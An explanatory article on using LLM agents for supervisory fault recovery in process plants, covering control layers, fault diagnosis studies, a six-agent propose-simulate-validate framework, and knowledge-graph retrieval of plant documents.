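# LLM agents for fault-tolerant control in process plants: how they work and how their safety would be assured

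## Faults, control layers and the operator's role in a process plant

Active fault-tolerant control means detecting and diagnosing a fault while a plant is running, then changing the control so that the plant stays safe and, if possible, keeps producing. In refineries, chemical works and similar process plants, automatic equipment deals with the faults its designers foresaw, and human operators deal with most of the rest. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators read alarms, procedures, drawings and process trends, then decide how to bring the plant to a safe operating mode without triggering a shutdown. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, propose working out such decisions with software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind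 of AI system behind chatbots.

### A reactor and its layers of control

In a continuous stirred-tank reactor, reactants flow steadily into a vessel, an agitator mixes them while they react, and the product mixture flows out. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulate a small reactor of this kind in *From Detection to Action*, the group's main experimental study. Two reactants, A and D, enter through an inlet valve. A reacts with D to form B, and some of A turns into C in a parallel reaction. A pump draws the liquid out, and coolant flows through a cooling valve and a jacket around the vessel.

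The vessel is hazardous because the reaction is exothermic, meaning that it gives off heat. Reaction rates rise steeply with temperature, so a hotter mixture releases heat faster, while the heat the jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between reactor and coolant. Past a certain point the cooling cannot keep up and the temperature climbs on its own, which is called a runaway reaction. *Control systems*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats exothermic reactions as particularly demanding because the loss of a single utility, such as cooling or agitation, can create a hazard.

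Sensors measure the temperature, the level and the flows, and three PID loops act on the measurements. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller compares a measurement with its setpoint, which is the target value, and computes an actuator command u from the error e between the two:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants when they tune the loop. One loop holds the feed rate by moving the inlet valve, another holds the level by varying the pump's outflow, and a third holds the temperature by moving the cooling valve. These loops form the fast automatic layer called regulatory control. They disturb one another, since extra feed raises both the level and the heat release.

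Supervisory control is the slower layer above the PID loops. It chooses operating modes, sequences and setpoints. The simulated reactor has three modes (start-up, normal operation and shut-down) and three supervisory setpoints (temperature, level and inlet flow). When an operator lowers the inlet-flow setpoint, the PID loop moves the valve. When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts the operator that something needs attention.

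The remaining layers are for cases where the control system and the operator have not been enough. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. On the reactor, an interlock might keep the inlet valve shut while no coolant is flowing. HSE uses "interlock" only for logic that prevents a dangerous command, and "trip" for logic that detects that the process has crossed a limit and then drives it to a safe state. The safety instrumented system performs these trips with its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as a separate shut-off valve on the feed line. Relief valves and rupture discs come last. These mechanical parts open when the pressure exceeds a set value, and they need neither software nor an operator. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists both among a plant's protection layers but warns that their effectiveness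 is sensitive to the service they are in.

An accident described by AIChE (2019) shows what each layer is for. An operator was trying to push a slurry through the system before it solidified. The pressure control was in manual mode, so he could apply more pressure than usual. The high-pressure interlock was bypassed, so it did not stop him at the design limit. Staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked after earlier openings. A vessel ruptured in a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion, and the blast and hot caustic liquid injured 29 people. The site habitually defeated safeguards to keep production going. Raising the pressure was an attempt at recovery that was reasonable on its own terms, but it led to disaster because no lower layer could still override the operator's decision.

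### Faults and the classical ways of tolerating them

A fault is a departure of a component from its normal condition, while a failure is the loss of a function that the component or system has to perform. Fouling, the build-up of deposits on a heat-transfer surface, is a fault. At first the temperature stays at its setpoint because the temperature loop compensates by opening the cooling valve further, and only the valve position shows that anything has changed. Once the valve is fully open, the loop cannot increase the cooling any more, so the temperature rises and the cooling has failed. Fault-tolerant control is meant to act after a fault occurs but before it leads to a failure.

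Responding to a fault first requires detecting abnormal behaviour and then diagnosing its probable cause and location. For the simulated reactor, Vyas and colleagues recorded the mean, standard deviation and percentile limits of the main signals during fault-free operation, and they treat a departure from those ranges as a symptom. The signals include balance residuals, such as the mass-balance residual, which is the inflow minus the outflow minus the rate at which liquid accumulates in the vessel. This residual stays near zero in a fault-free plant, but a leak or an inaccurate flow meter shifts it.

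An observer extends the same idea to the whole process. Engineers run a mathematical model of the plant alongside the real one, feed it the same inputs and correct it with the measurements. They monitor the difference between the predicted and measured values. With several observers, each sensitive to a different set of faults, the pattern of differences indicates which component is faulty.

Passive fault-tolerant control needs no diagnosis. It uses one fixed controller with enough margin to cope with a chosen set of faults, which makes operation more cautious when nothing is wrong. Active fault-tolerant control makes a change after a fault appears. It may reconfigure the system, for example by switching from a degraded pump to a standby or replacing a broken sensor's reading with an estimate. Model predictive control is more flexible. At each step, an optimiser searches for the sequence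 of inputs over a coming time window that minimises an objective function while keeping every variable within its limits. The controller applies the first input, measures again and repeats the calculation. If diagnosis shows that the cooling valve can no longer open beyond a fifth of its travel, that figure can be added as a new limit for the next calculation. Plants also rely on predefined procedures, such as cause-and-effect matrices, which assign a fixed response to each listed condition.

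These methods are predictable because the same inputs produce the same output, and engineers can analyse and test each branch before the plant starts. Vyas and colleagues call them indispensable for the faults that designers anticipated. Because their responses are designed in advance, they are weaker against faults that nobody anticipated. A pattern of residuals identifies a component only if somebody has already worked out which fault produces which pattern. Reconfiguration logic has no branch for a situation that nobody considered, and a predictive controller whose model no longer matches the damaged plant will compute the best moves for the undamaged one.

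Some methods depend less on this foresight than others. A robust controller tolerates any disturbance within its design bounds, whether or not anyone anticipated it, and the tutorial cites a 2017 model-based method by Olivier and Craig that aims to be robust to unanticipated faults. Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control policy by trial and reward. Vyas and colleagues say its use in the process industries is limited because it needs a lot of training data, transfers poorly between systems and requires a carefully designed reward function.

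### From the alarm to the recovery

Suppose the high-temperature alarm sounds on the reactor. The operator has to confirm that the alarm is genuine, find the cause, work out which actions the plant permits in its present mode, choose one, carry it out and check whether it works. Several causes could produce this alarm. Deposits may have fouled the cooling jacket, in which case the cooling valve has gradually opened to its limit. The valve may be stuck nearly closed, which also limits cooling. The agitator may have lost its blades; HSE notes that shaft speed does not reveal this and recommends measuring torque. Or the temperature sensor may be reading too high, in which case the control loop has been overcooling the reactor and it is actually too cold.

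These causes call for different responses. Lowering the temperature setpoint achieves nothing if the cooling is already at its maximum. Lowering the inlet-flow setpoint helps against both fouling and a stuck valve because less feed produces less heat, but it also lowers production. With a faulty sensor, the same cut lowers production without removing the real danger, which is that unreacted material can accumulate in an overcooled reactor and later react all at once.

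The information needed to answer such questions is spread across many documents. These include the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows equipment, pipes, instruments and valves, as well as interlock lists, cause-and-effect matrices, descriptions of the control logic, operating limits and maintenance records. Some of the information exists only as informal procedure. An operator responding to an alarm has little time to consult these documents.

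Alarms usually come in groups. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a rate above what an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and considers the flood over when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, people can perhaps keep up with ten simple alarms in ten minutes for a short while, but rates in the hundreds, lasting for hours, are common. During such a flood, operators are likely to miss the most important alarms.

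The July 1994 explosion at a Texaco refinery in Wales involved several of these difficulties. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. To discover that the valve was shut, someone had to doubt the indication and compare it with other measurements. Better reasoning about the displayed data would not have been enough by itself, because those data were wrong.

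Serious faults are also rare, so operators get little chance to practise handling them. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, argue that people under stress fall back on memory and rules of thumb and drift from the official procedure. They also point to a possible labour shortage, with an estimate that more than 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2030. That estimate covers all of manufacturing and does not count control-room staff separately. Vyas and colleagues mention a more specific problem, which is that expertise varies between shifts.

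HSE assumes that, in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action in one of every ten demands. Exceptional care with alarm design, instructions, training and monitoring may reduce this to one in a hundred. Under guidance that HSE relays, safety-related alarms should have a written response that is simple, obvious and invariant. An unfamiliar fault has no such response, so operators probably fail more often than one time in ten when they try to recover from one.

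### What LLM agents are meant to add

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It answers a prompt by generating these words or fragments one at a time. It usually picks each one partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM reads context, calls tools such as a database or a simulator, and proposes actions. In the designs of Vyas and colleagues, the agent works at the supervisory layer, where it proposes a mode or a setpoint. A validator outside the model checks each proposal before it reaches the plant. The PID loops and safety systems stay in place.

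Researchers have not always kept LLMs out of direct control. Vyas and Mercangöz let an LLM set the heater power on a laboratory rig. A year later, Vyas and colleagues judged LLMs unsuitable as direct controllers because they may invent component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore an actuator's limits. The regulator HSE was similarly cautious in a guide that predates LLMs. It describes expert systems as normally a support tool for operators, and regards any learning system in direct control of a process as novel, with a risk assessment that should reflect that novelty.

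Proponents expect the agents to use plant knowledge that conventional software cannot easily process. An LLM can read a fault description in a maintenance log or a note on a drawing and relate it to the current symptoms without an engineer first turning it into a rule. The most ambitious claim is that agents could therefore propose recoveries from faults nobody listed in advance. Vyas and colleagues also expect that engineers could add a new fault, sensor or actuator by extending a database of plant knowledge, without redesigning the controller.

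The published tests support less than that. The experimenters defined the faults beforehand and assumed that a separate monitoring system had already located them. Vyas and colleagues concede that a simulator can check an action only against faults that someone has modelled, so it cannot check the response to a truly novel fault, even if the model proposes a sensible action. An agent's ability to suggest an action for an unlisted fault therefore shows much less than an ability to recover from that fault safely.

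An LLM can also explain each proposal in ordinary language, giving reasons that an operator can read and dispute. This is useful for oversight, but a fluent explanation is not evidence that the action is safe, and a tired operator may well mistake it for evidence.

Mansouri, Reuthe and colleagues (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark and the company SiC Systems, claim in *AAOSC* that agent-based control systems, a wider family than LLM agents, shorten deviations and avert shutdowns. Their closed-loop example is a simulation of continuous production of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. Agents laid over a model predictive controller shortened the deviations that faults caused, by an amount the article does not state. Decision trees and autoencoders (neural networks that flag unusual data) detected the faults, so the example is weak evidence about LLMs, and the article presents it only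 as a proof of concept. The article also says that language models lack the consistency and reproducibility that process regulation needs unless a fixed workflow constrains them. Averted shutdowns are an ambiguous measure because shutting down is sometimes the right decision, as it was at Milford Haven, where people resisted it.

The tutorial is candid about where the method does not belong. Vyas and colleagues name three situations:

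- A rule base already captures the recovery problem, so that the agent would only be looking up an answer.
- The process demands a reaction within milliseconds. A single model call in the reactor tests took about two to three seconds.
- The set of possible faults is narrow enough for deterministic reconfiguration.

The simulated reactor comes close to meeting the last condition. It has three faults, and one rule would handle both cooling faults: if the controller has set cooling to maximum and the temperature still rises, lower the inlet flow. The reactor is a convenient test bed, but it does not need an LLM. The case for the method rests on larger plants with slow dynamics, many interacting faults and knowledge spread over many documents. Vyas and colleagues leave open how recovery success and decision time will change at that scale.

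## How an LLM agent system turns a fault report into a recovery action

A recovery agent starts from a fault report, which monitoring software produces from plant data. Ideally the report gives the symptom (reactor temperature high and rising), the type of fault (fouling), its location (the cooling jacket) and the software's confidence in that diagnosis. Many detectors provide only some of this information. A statistical detector may raise an alarm and list the variables that deviate most, without naming a fault. A trained classifier picks a fault from a fixed list and gives a probability. Vyas and colleagues designed recovery agents that receive a typed symptom and a named fault, but they don't mention a probability in their published description.

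### Explaining a diagnosis

Several research groups use LLMs only to explain faults that other software has detected. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) connects an LLM to PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool that combines plant data with physics-based models of the components. The work is aimed at nuclear plants, where an operator needs to know why something is wrong before choosing a response.

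Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *FaultExplainer*, took the same approach to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that serves as a standard benchmark. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, with 41 measured and 12 manipulated variables. Of its 21 built-in faults, 15 have known causes. FaultExplainer detects faults with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the plant's variables jointly vary most during normal operation. The software standardises each new set of readings x using the normal means and standard deviations, then computes

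T² = xᵀ P Λₐ⁻¹ Pᵀ x

P holds the *a* directions that the analysis retains, and Λₐ holds the variance of the normal data along each of them. T² measures how far the plant has moved from its average condition. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the plant normally varies little. An alarm sounds when T² exceeds a threshold derived from a chosen false-alarm probability. A further calculation ranks the variables by their contribution to T². The LLM receives the top-ranked variables and a description of the process, then writes a probable root cause and an account of how the disturbance spread.

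Khan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, with and without a list of historical root causes. Withholding the list simulates a fault that the plant has never had. The explanations were plausible and gave operators something to act on, but the models occasionally hallucinated. They also depended on the variables that PCA had selected, so a poor selection could lead to a well-written but wrong explanation.

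*A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that handles uncertainty more explicitly. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, and the LLM answers by calling neural-network classifiers. If a single network gives one fault a probability of at least 0.95, the LLM reports that fault. Otherwise, the LLM calls an ensemble of networks, each trained on different data, and also reports other possible faults. On difficult faults, the ensemble was right 73.67% of the time, compared with 68.04% for the single network.

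Liang and Sin tested ten LLMs on 100 Tennessee Eastman samples, half of them chosen for high uncertainty. An answer scored 1 if its main diagnosis was correct and 0.5 if the true fault appeared only among the alternatives. No model scored above about 0.83, even when it always followed the rule for choosing tools, and the half marks mean this figure probably overstates how often the main diagnosis was right. The LLMs made the classifiers' output easier to use but could not improve on it, because they had no other source of information about the fault.

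For one sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash named fault 15 with a confidence of about 30%, and listed fault 21 at 29.17% and fault 9 at 11.84%. The answer scored 0.5, which means the true fault was one of the alternatives. An operator who read the full answer would have known to check more than one fault, but a recovery agent that received only the label "fault 15" would have started from the wrong fault without knowing that the model rated another almost as likely.

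### When the diagnosis is wrong or the model overrides it

An LLM that sees plant data alongside a diagnosis may reject the diagnosis. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, measured how often this helps. Seven recent LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, covering normal operation and five faults, from a numerical summary of the data. They then diagnosed the same runs with the prediction of a specialist logistic regression classifier added to the prompt.

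| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLM alone (mean of seven) | 64.67% |
| LLM with the specialist's prediction | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the LLM's and the specialist's answers | 92.76% |

Placing an LLM above the classifier therefore lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points compared with the classifier alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). Most of the loss came from cases where the LLM did not adopt the classifier's correct answer. The final answer stayed wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier was right and the LLM was initially wrong. The LLM switched away from a correct answer in 15 of the 99 cases where it was initially right and the classifier was wrong.

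The models differed widely in how readily they accepted the specialist's corrections. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the 15 available to it. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58, but it also abandoned 9 of the 12 correct answers that the specialist contradicted. Kim then instructed the models to decide which source the evidence supported better. This reduced harmful acceptances but increased missed corrections, and accuracy fell slightly to 76.1%. Showing each model its own earlier answer reduced accuracy further, to 72.2%. Kim also ran four of the models with more reasoning effort. Their unaided accuracy rose by 5.2 points, but they did not clearly improve at combining the two sources.

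Kim's prompt may have encouraged some of this resistance to the specialist's prediction, since it described the prediction as a prior, not physical evidence. Kim also chose a specialist that made enough errors for disagreements to occur. A prompt that presented the fault as established might well make the model follow the report more often, which would help when the report is right and do harm when it is wrong. The experiment tested only diagnosis, but the same conflict arises for a recovery agent whenever its prompt contains both a fault label and measurements that seem to contradict it.

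In their main study, Vyas and colleagues assume that the monitoring layer has already located the fault, so their success rates describe recovery after a correct diagnosis. They chose small, fast models for structured decisions, and they argue that diagnosis needs broader evidence and more open-ended reasoning. They concede that checking and reprompting cannot make up for unreliable fault location, because the LLM may keep proposing plausible-sounding actions that do not apply.

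A recovery action can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. On the reactor, confusing a fouled jacket with a stuck cooling valve may do little harm, because a feed cut helps against both. Mistaking a faulty temperature sensor for either fault is more dangerous, because a feed cut does not remove the hazard. Diagnostic accuracy alone does not distinguish between these errors, so for recovery it would be more useful to measure how often the system confuses faults that need different actions.

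### The six agents

The framework from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University divides the operator's work, starting from the fault report, among six software components. All six are called agents, but only the Planning Agent and the Action Agent always use an LLM.

| Agent | Input | Output | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Sensor, actuator, alarm and event signals | Symptom and fault | Fixed code or a trained model, no LLM |
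| Planning | Symptom, fault and the plant's operating modes | Path to a safe operating mode | LLM |
| Action | Path, available actuators and their limits | Ordered commands or new setpoints | LLM |
| Simulation | Proposed action, fault and current plant state | Predicted behaviour and any violated limits | Fixed code |
| Validation | Proposed action and simulation results | Approval, or a list of failed checks | Mainly fixed code |
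| Reprompting | Failed checks and simulation results | Feedback for the next prompt | Text templates, or an LLM where no template fits |

When the Monitoring Agent finds a fault, it sets the plant state to "FAULT" and starts the other agents. After an approved intervention, it reports the expected disturbance as a new fault only if a measurement crosses a hard safety limit. This rule keeps the system from reacting to its own interventions, but it could delay the detection of a second fault that begins during the recovery.

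The Planning Agent uses a state machine that lists the plant's operating modes and the permitted transitions between them. Each transition has a guard, a condition that must hold before the plant may make that transition. The state machine is stored in the plant knowledge graph, a machine-readable network of equipment, modes and limits. A database query retrieves the relevant part of the state machine and adds it to the prompt, which instructs the LLM to list the paths whose guards hold and propose the least risky one.

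Ordinary graph-search software could also list those paths, and Vyas and colleagues say the LLM is not meant to replace it. They see the LLM as useful for reading notes, explaining proposals, and handling recoveries that have to balance several interacting setpoints.

The Action Agent translates the chosen path into instructions for equipment. A second query retrieves the actuators that serve the affected function, with their permitted commands and limits. The instructions might be to open a valve to 30% and start a pump at half speed. For the stirred-tank reactor, they are new values for the three supervisory setpoints.

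The Simulation Agent runs the proposal on the digital twin, here a simulation model of the plant, with the reported fault active. It also gives the model the starting conditions, the timing of each step and the applicable interlocks. The Validation Agent then checks that the simulated plant reaches the target mode in time without violating an interlock or an operating limit, that the temperature or level does not overshoot too far, and that no command requires an actuator to move faster or further than it can.

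If a check fails, the Reprompting Agent sends the reason back to the stage that caused the problem. The Planning Agent must find another path if the path was inadmissible, and the Action Agent revises the setpoints if they were at fault. If no proposal passes within the time allowed, the safety system takes control. The feedback can still mislead the LLM, since a rejected setpoint may result from an earlier mistake in choosing the mode.

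### The loop in three equations

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues condense the process into three equations. The first describes how the software builds the prompt:

pₜ = Φ(xₜ, fₜ, R(K, xₜ, fₜ), hₜ)

At the time t of each supervisory decision, the function Φ assembles the prompt pₜ from four inputs. The first two are the plant state xₜ, which includes measurements such as temperature and level, and the fault report fₜ. The third is the part of the knowledge graph K that the retrieval function R selects as relevant to this state and fault. The fourth is the history hₜ, which holds the reasons for earlier rejections and is empty on the first attempt.

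The second equation describes the proposal:

âₜ ∼ πθ(· | pₜ), with âₜ ∈ A

The symbol πθ stands for the LLM with parameters θ. Given the prompt, the LLM defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and ∼ means that the proposed action âₜ is sampled from this distribution. A is the set of admissible supervisory actions, such as the plant's available modes or setpoints within their permitted ranges. An LLM can generate text outside A, for example by naming a valve that does not exist, so other software has to enforce the condition âₜ ∈ A by parsing the answer into a fixed format and then checking it.

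The third equation describes that check:

zₜ = V(xₜ, âₜ, K, M)

V is the validator and zₜ is its verdict. M is the model that predicts the action's effect, either a deterministic table of mode transitions or a digital twin. The system applies the action only if zₜ is "accept". Otherwise it adds the reason for the rejection to hₜ, builds a new prompt and samples again. After a fixed number of failures (five for the reactor), a predefined fallback takes over.

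Suppose the cooling jacket has fouled and the cooling valve is fully open. The LLM first proposes lowering the temperature setpoint. In the simulation, the valve cannot open any further and the temperature keeps rising, so the validator rejects the proposal. The next prompt includes the reason for the rejection, and the LLM proposes reducing the inlet flow. The simulated temperature then returns to its normal range, and the validator accepts the proposal.

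Now suppose that the jacket is clean and the temperature sensor reads too high, but the monitoring software has again reported fouling. Although the fault report fₜ does not appear in the third equation, the check depends on the diagnosis because the implementation gives the simulation the reported fault as an input. The simulation starts from the false temperature and includes fouling that does not exist, so the feed cut may well pass the check. The diagnostic error then affects both the proposal and its test, and repeating the loop will not reveal it.

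Vyas and colleagues describe a simulation of one current fault. One precaution would be to simulate each proposed action under every fault that the detector considers likely, and accept only actions that are safe under all of them. In Liang and Sin's example, this would mean testing against faults 15, 21 and 9. The fault report would have to include the alternative faults and their probabilities, and each extra simulation would take time.

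### From a heater switch to a supervisory planner

The design began with a simpler experiment at Imperial. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes how three LLM agents controlled a heater on a small Arduino microcontroller board. An operator agent read the temperature and chose whether to switch the heater on or off. A validator agent checked the choice, and if it rejected it, a reprompter agent helped to revise it. The rule was to switch the heater off above 27°C and on below 25°C, which an ordinary thermostat can do. The experiment was meant to test whether criticism and a second attempt would improve the decisions.

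Reprompting improved accuracy, especially for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 made the correct choice on the first attempt in 60.04% of cases, and in 85.34% after reprompting. GPT-4 improved from 93.75% to 96.09%, while GPT-4o had little room for improvement at 99.63%. However, the validator had the correct rule, so the reprompter was guiding the operator agent towards a known answer. In a plant fault, the correct answer isn't known in advance, so the later versions need a simulator to predict the effects of proposals, which are then judged by those effects.

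Correct decisions did not guarantee good control. GPT-4o chose correctly almost every time but still left the temperature outside the intended band for 1,174 of 2,400 seconds. GPT-4 made only 128 decisions in 40 minutes, about one every 19 seconds, and the temperature was outside the band for more than half the time. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute GPT-4's result to its slow answers, which left the previous command in force for too long. Some overshoot was unavoidable because the heater still gave off stored heat after it switched off.

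A 2025 conference paper by Gill, Vyas and colleagues extended the design to fault handling in process plants, and Vyas and colleagues cite it as the source of the agents and workflow in their tutorial. By 2026 the operator agent had been split into a Planning agent, which chooses the mode, and an Action agent, which chooses the commands. The knowledge graph supplies facts about the plant, and a separate simulation tests each action. The validator in the heater experiment was an LLM agent, so it could make the same kinds of mistake as the agent it was checking. In the 2026 design, fixed code performs most of the checks. For the reactor, the researchers also moved the LLM above the PID loops, where a delay of a few seconds matters less than it did at the heater switch.

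### How much authority each design gives the model

Vyas and colleagues state that the LLM never holds execution authority, because every proposal must pass the validator. The LLM cannot send commands directly to the plant, but no operator approves its proposals, so any that the validator accepts take effect automatically. In practice, the LLM has authority over every action the validator would accept. This may be only a narrow range of setpoints if the validator is strict, but it could include many harmful actions if the validator checks only whether equipment names exist.

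The LLM's authority also differs between the two test plants. On the reactor, the LLM chooses setpoints and the PID loops control how the reactor reaches them. On the mixing module, a laboratory unit with four tanks, the LLM chooses which valves and pumps to switch on, so it controls the equipment more directly. The researchers call both roles "supervisory".

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) places the LLM in a monitoring layer that can only observe. Software converts measurements, control-system states, piping drawings and operating procedures into text for the LLM to interpret. Deterministic verification and execution agents make the safety-critical decisions. The LLM still proposes actions, and Schall describes its role as advisory. As in the Imperial design, fixed code can reject the model's proposals.

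The main difference is that Imperial's system uses conventional software to identify the fault and an LLM to plan the response, while Schall's system also uses the LLM to interpret the plant's condition. In Schall's system, the LLM may therefore misinterpret the fault, so an independent check of the plant's condition is at least as important as a check of the proposed action. Schall reports that the verification layer caught every invalid proposal of the kinds it was built to detect, but a valid command can still be the wrong response to the actual fault.

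Supervisory agents in manufacturing can have a wider range of tasks. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart dissertation, places LLM agents above a digital twin that connects them to the automation system. The twin describes the current state and provides functions that the agents can call. An agent interprets a user's task, plans the process and produces a structured command, which the twin translates into an operation. The existing controllers remain in place, but the LLM decides how to coordinate them.

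Accounts of the safeguards in this work differ. Vyas and Mercangöz say that a 2024 framework by Xia and colleagues used the digital twin to supply context, but not to validate the LLM's actions or return criticism to it. Vyas and colleagues describe a 2025 version in which digital twins and simulation models also help evaluate proposed actions. Either way, a correctly formatted command can still be unsafe, and Xia lists the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation of the approach.

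## Supplying and verifying plant knowledge

An LLM may have learned from training that a standby pump can take over from a failed one, but it has no information on whether a particular plant has a standby pump, what its tag is, or which valves connect it to the right tank. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) notes that companies often keep their piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs) confidential, so these may be missing from a model's training data. When asked about such a plant, the model can give a fluent but invented answer. Tags add to the confusion, because many plants have a pump tagged P101.

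An agent therefore needs the plant's own documents, which hold different parts of the answer:

- The P&ID shows how pipes connect the equipment, and gives details such as the position a valve takes when its power fails.
- The cause-and-effect matrix lists which valves close and which pumps stop when a given trip condition occurs.
- The interlock list gives the conditions that block a command, such as starting a pump while its suction valve is closed.
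- Operating limits give the permitted range of each variable, which may differ between modes.
- Procedures give the order of the steps, for example opening a valve before starting the pump behind it.

### Writing the plant into the prompt

The simplest way to supply this knowledge is to include a description of the plant in every prompt. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) compares three forms of description on a simulated mixing module, which fills three tanks with different liquids and then empties them one after another into a fourth. The simulated fault was a clogged pipe, and the correct response was to raise the power of the main pump, P101.

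The first description was plain text about the module's purpose, equipment and sequence of steps. The second was the simulation's source code in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. The third combined a diagram of the state machine with the P&ID. A script checked each proposal, and the LLM received a new prompt if the proposal failed. Each run required 15 actions.

| Model | Description | Correct actions | Missed actions | Wrong actions | Reprompts | Tokens (thousands) |
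|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain text | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | Modelica code | 12 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | State machine and P&ID | 14 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain text | 13 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Modelica code | 12 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 113.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | State machine and P&ID | 13 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 40.5 |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes, and their number determines the cost. GPT-4o-mini used twice as many tokens as GPT-4o on the same plain text, so the totals evidently include the extra prompts as well as the description.

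Plain text did best with GPT-4o and tied with the diagrams on correct actions with GPT-4o-mini. Modelica code did worst with both models. Gill and colleagues suspect that the models had seen little Modelica in training. The plain text also had the advantage of giving the control sequence step by step, whereas the models had to work it out from the code.

All the missed actions concerned pumps, and the remedy for the clog was to raise the pump's power. These actions could reach the simulated plant despite the script's checks because the program executed the latest proposal once the reprompts ran out. In the same paper's framework, a safety system handles that situation.

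This is an early result from one fault on one module. The researchers set the models' temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) to zero and saw no need for many repeated runs. Differences of one or two actions could easily disappear with another fault or slightly different wording. OpenAI released both models in 2024, and newer models may read Modelica better.

### The plant as a graph

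A prompt can hold a description of one module but not of a whole refinery. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds only the relevant parts to the prompt. The basic version cuts the documents into passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question. This works poorly when the answer depends on a chain of connections. For example, a passage about a failed pump may not mention the bypass, and a passage about the bypass may not mention the interlock that blocks it.

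Graph RAG retrieves a connected part of a knowledge graph instead. The graph consists of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "P102 – belongs to – bypass line". Software can follow these statements from one item to the next.

In their main study, Vyas and colleagues organise the graph with CPSMod, an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations. Its schema defines what a pump, a fault or a transition is and how they can relate. The pumps, faults and transitions of a particular plant are described separately as instances, so engineers can reuse the schema for another plant and fill in new instances.

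CPSMod combines five modules, most of them derived from German or international standards:

| Module | What it describes |
|---|---|
| VDI 2206 | Structure: systems, modules and components |
| VDI 3682 | Functions, and the flows of product, energy and information between them |
| UML State Machine | Operating states, transitions and their guards |
| OpenMath | Equations for continuous behaviour |
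| DIN 17359 | Condition monitoring, symptoms and faults |

The links between the modules are what make the graph useful for recovery. A fault affects a component, the component performs a function, and the function is active in certain operating states. Gill, Jeleniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Representing Time-Continuous Behavior of Cyber-Physical Systems in Knowledge Graphs*, explain how equations fit into this structure. They attach a mathematical model to each function and store every equation as operators with their arguments. For a tank with cross-sectional area A and level L, the balance

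A · dL/dt = F_in − F_out

would appear as a derivative operator applied to L, with F_out linked to the pump that produces the outflow. A program can then find that the pump affects the level. They tested the representation on an aircraft actuator with a somewhat different set of modules, which did not yet include the state machine or the fault vocabulary.

The agents retrieve information with SPARQL, a query language for such graphs. Engineers write the queries in advance as templates, and the software fills in the current fault and state. The LLM therefore cannot write a faulty query, and engineers can test every template before use. But a template retrieves only the relations its author thought relevant, so the agents may miss a relation they need to recover from an unforeseen fault, even if the graph contains it.

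### From a failed pump to the bypass

Suppose the main pump P101 fails when the mixing module is about to empty tank B201. The Planning Agent's query retrieves the relevant states and transitions. The graph contains two routes for emptying the tank, one through P101 and one through the bypass pump P102. The guard on the P101 route does not hold because that pump has failed, so the LLM chooses the state in which the module empties B201 through P102.

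The Action Agent then needs the equipment for that state. In simplified form, with illustrative names, its query might look like this:

```
SELECT ?actuator ?command
WHERE {
  Empty_B201_bypass   requires   ?actuator .
  ?actuator           accepts    ?command .
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks for the database to fill. Here it would return P102 with the commands "on" and "off", and the outlet valve of B201 with "open" and "closed". In CPSMod the path is longer and runs from the process through its functions, modules and components to the actuators. The software adds the result to the prompt, with instructions for interpreting the vocabulary. The LLM should then propose opening the valve, starting P102 and leaving P101 off.

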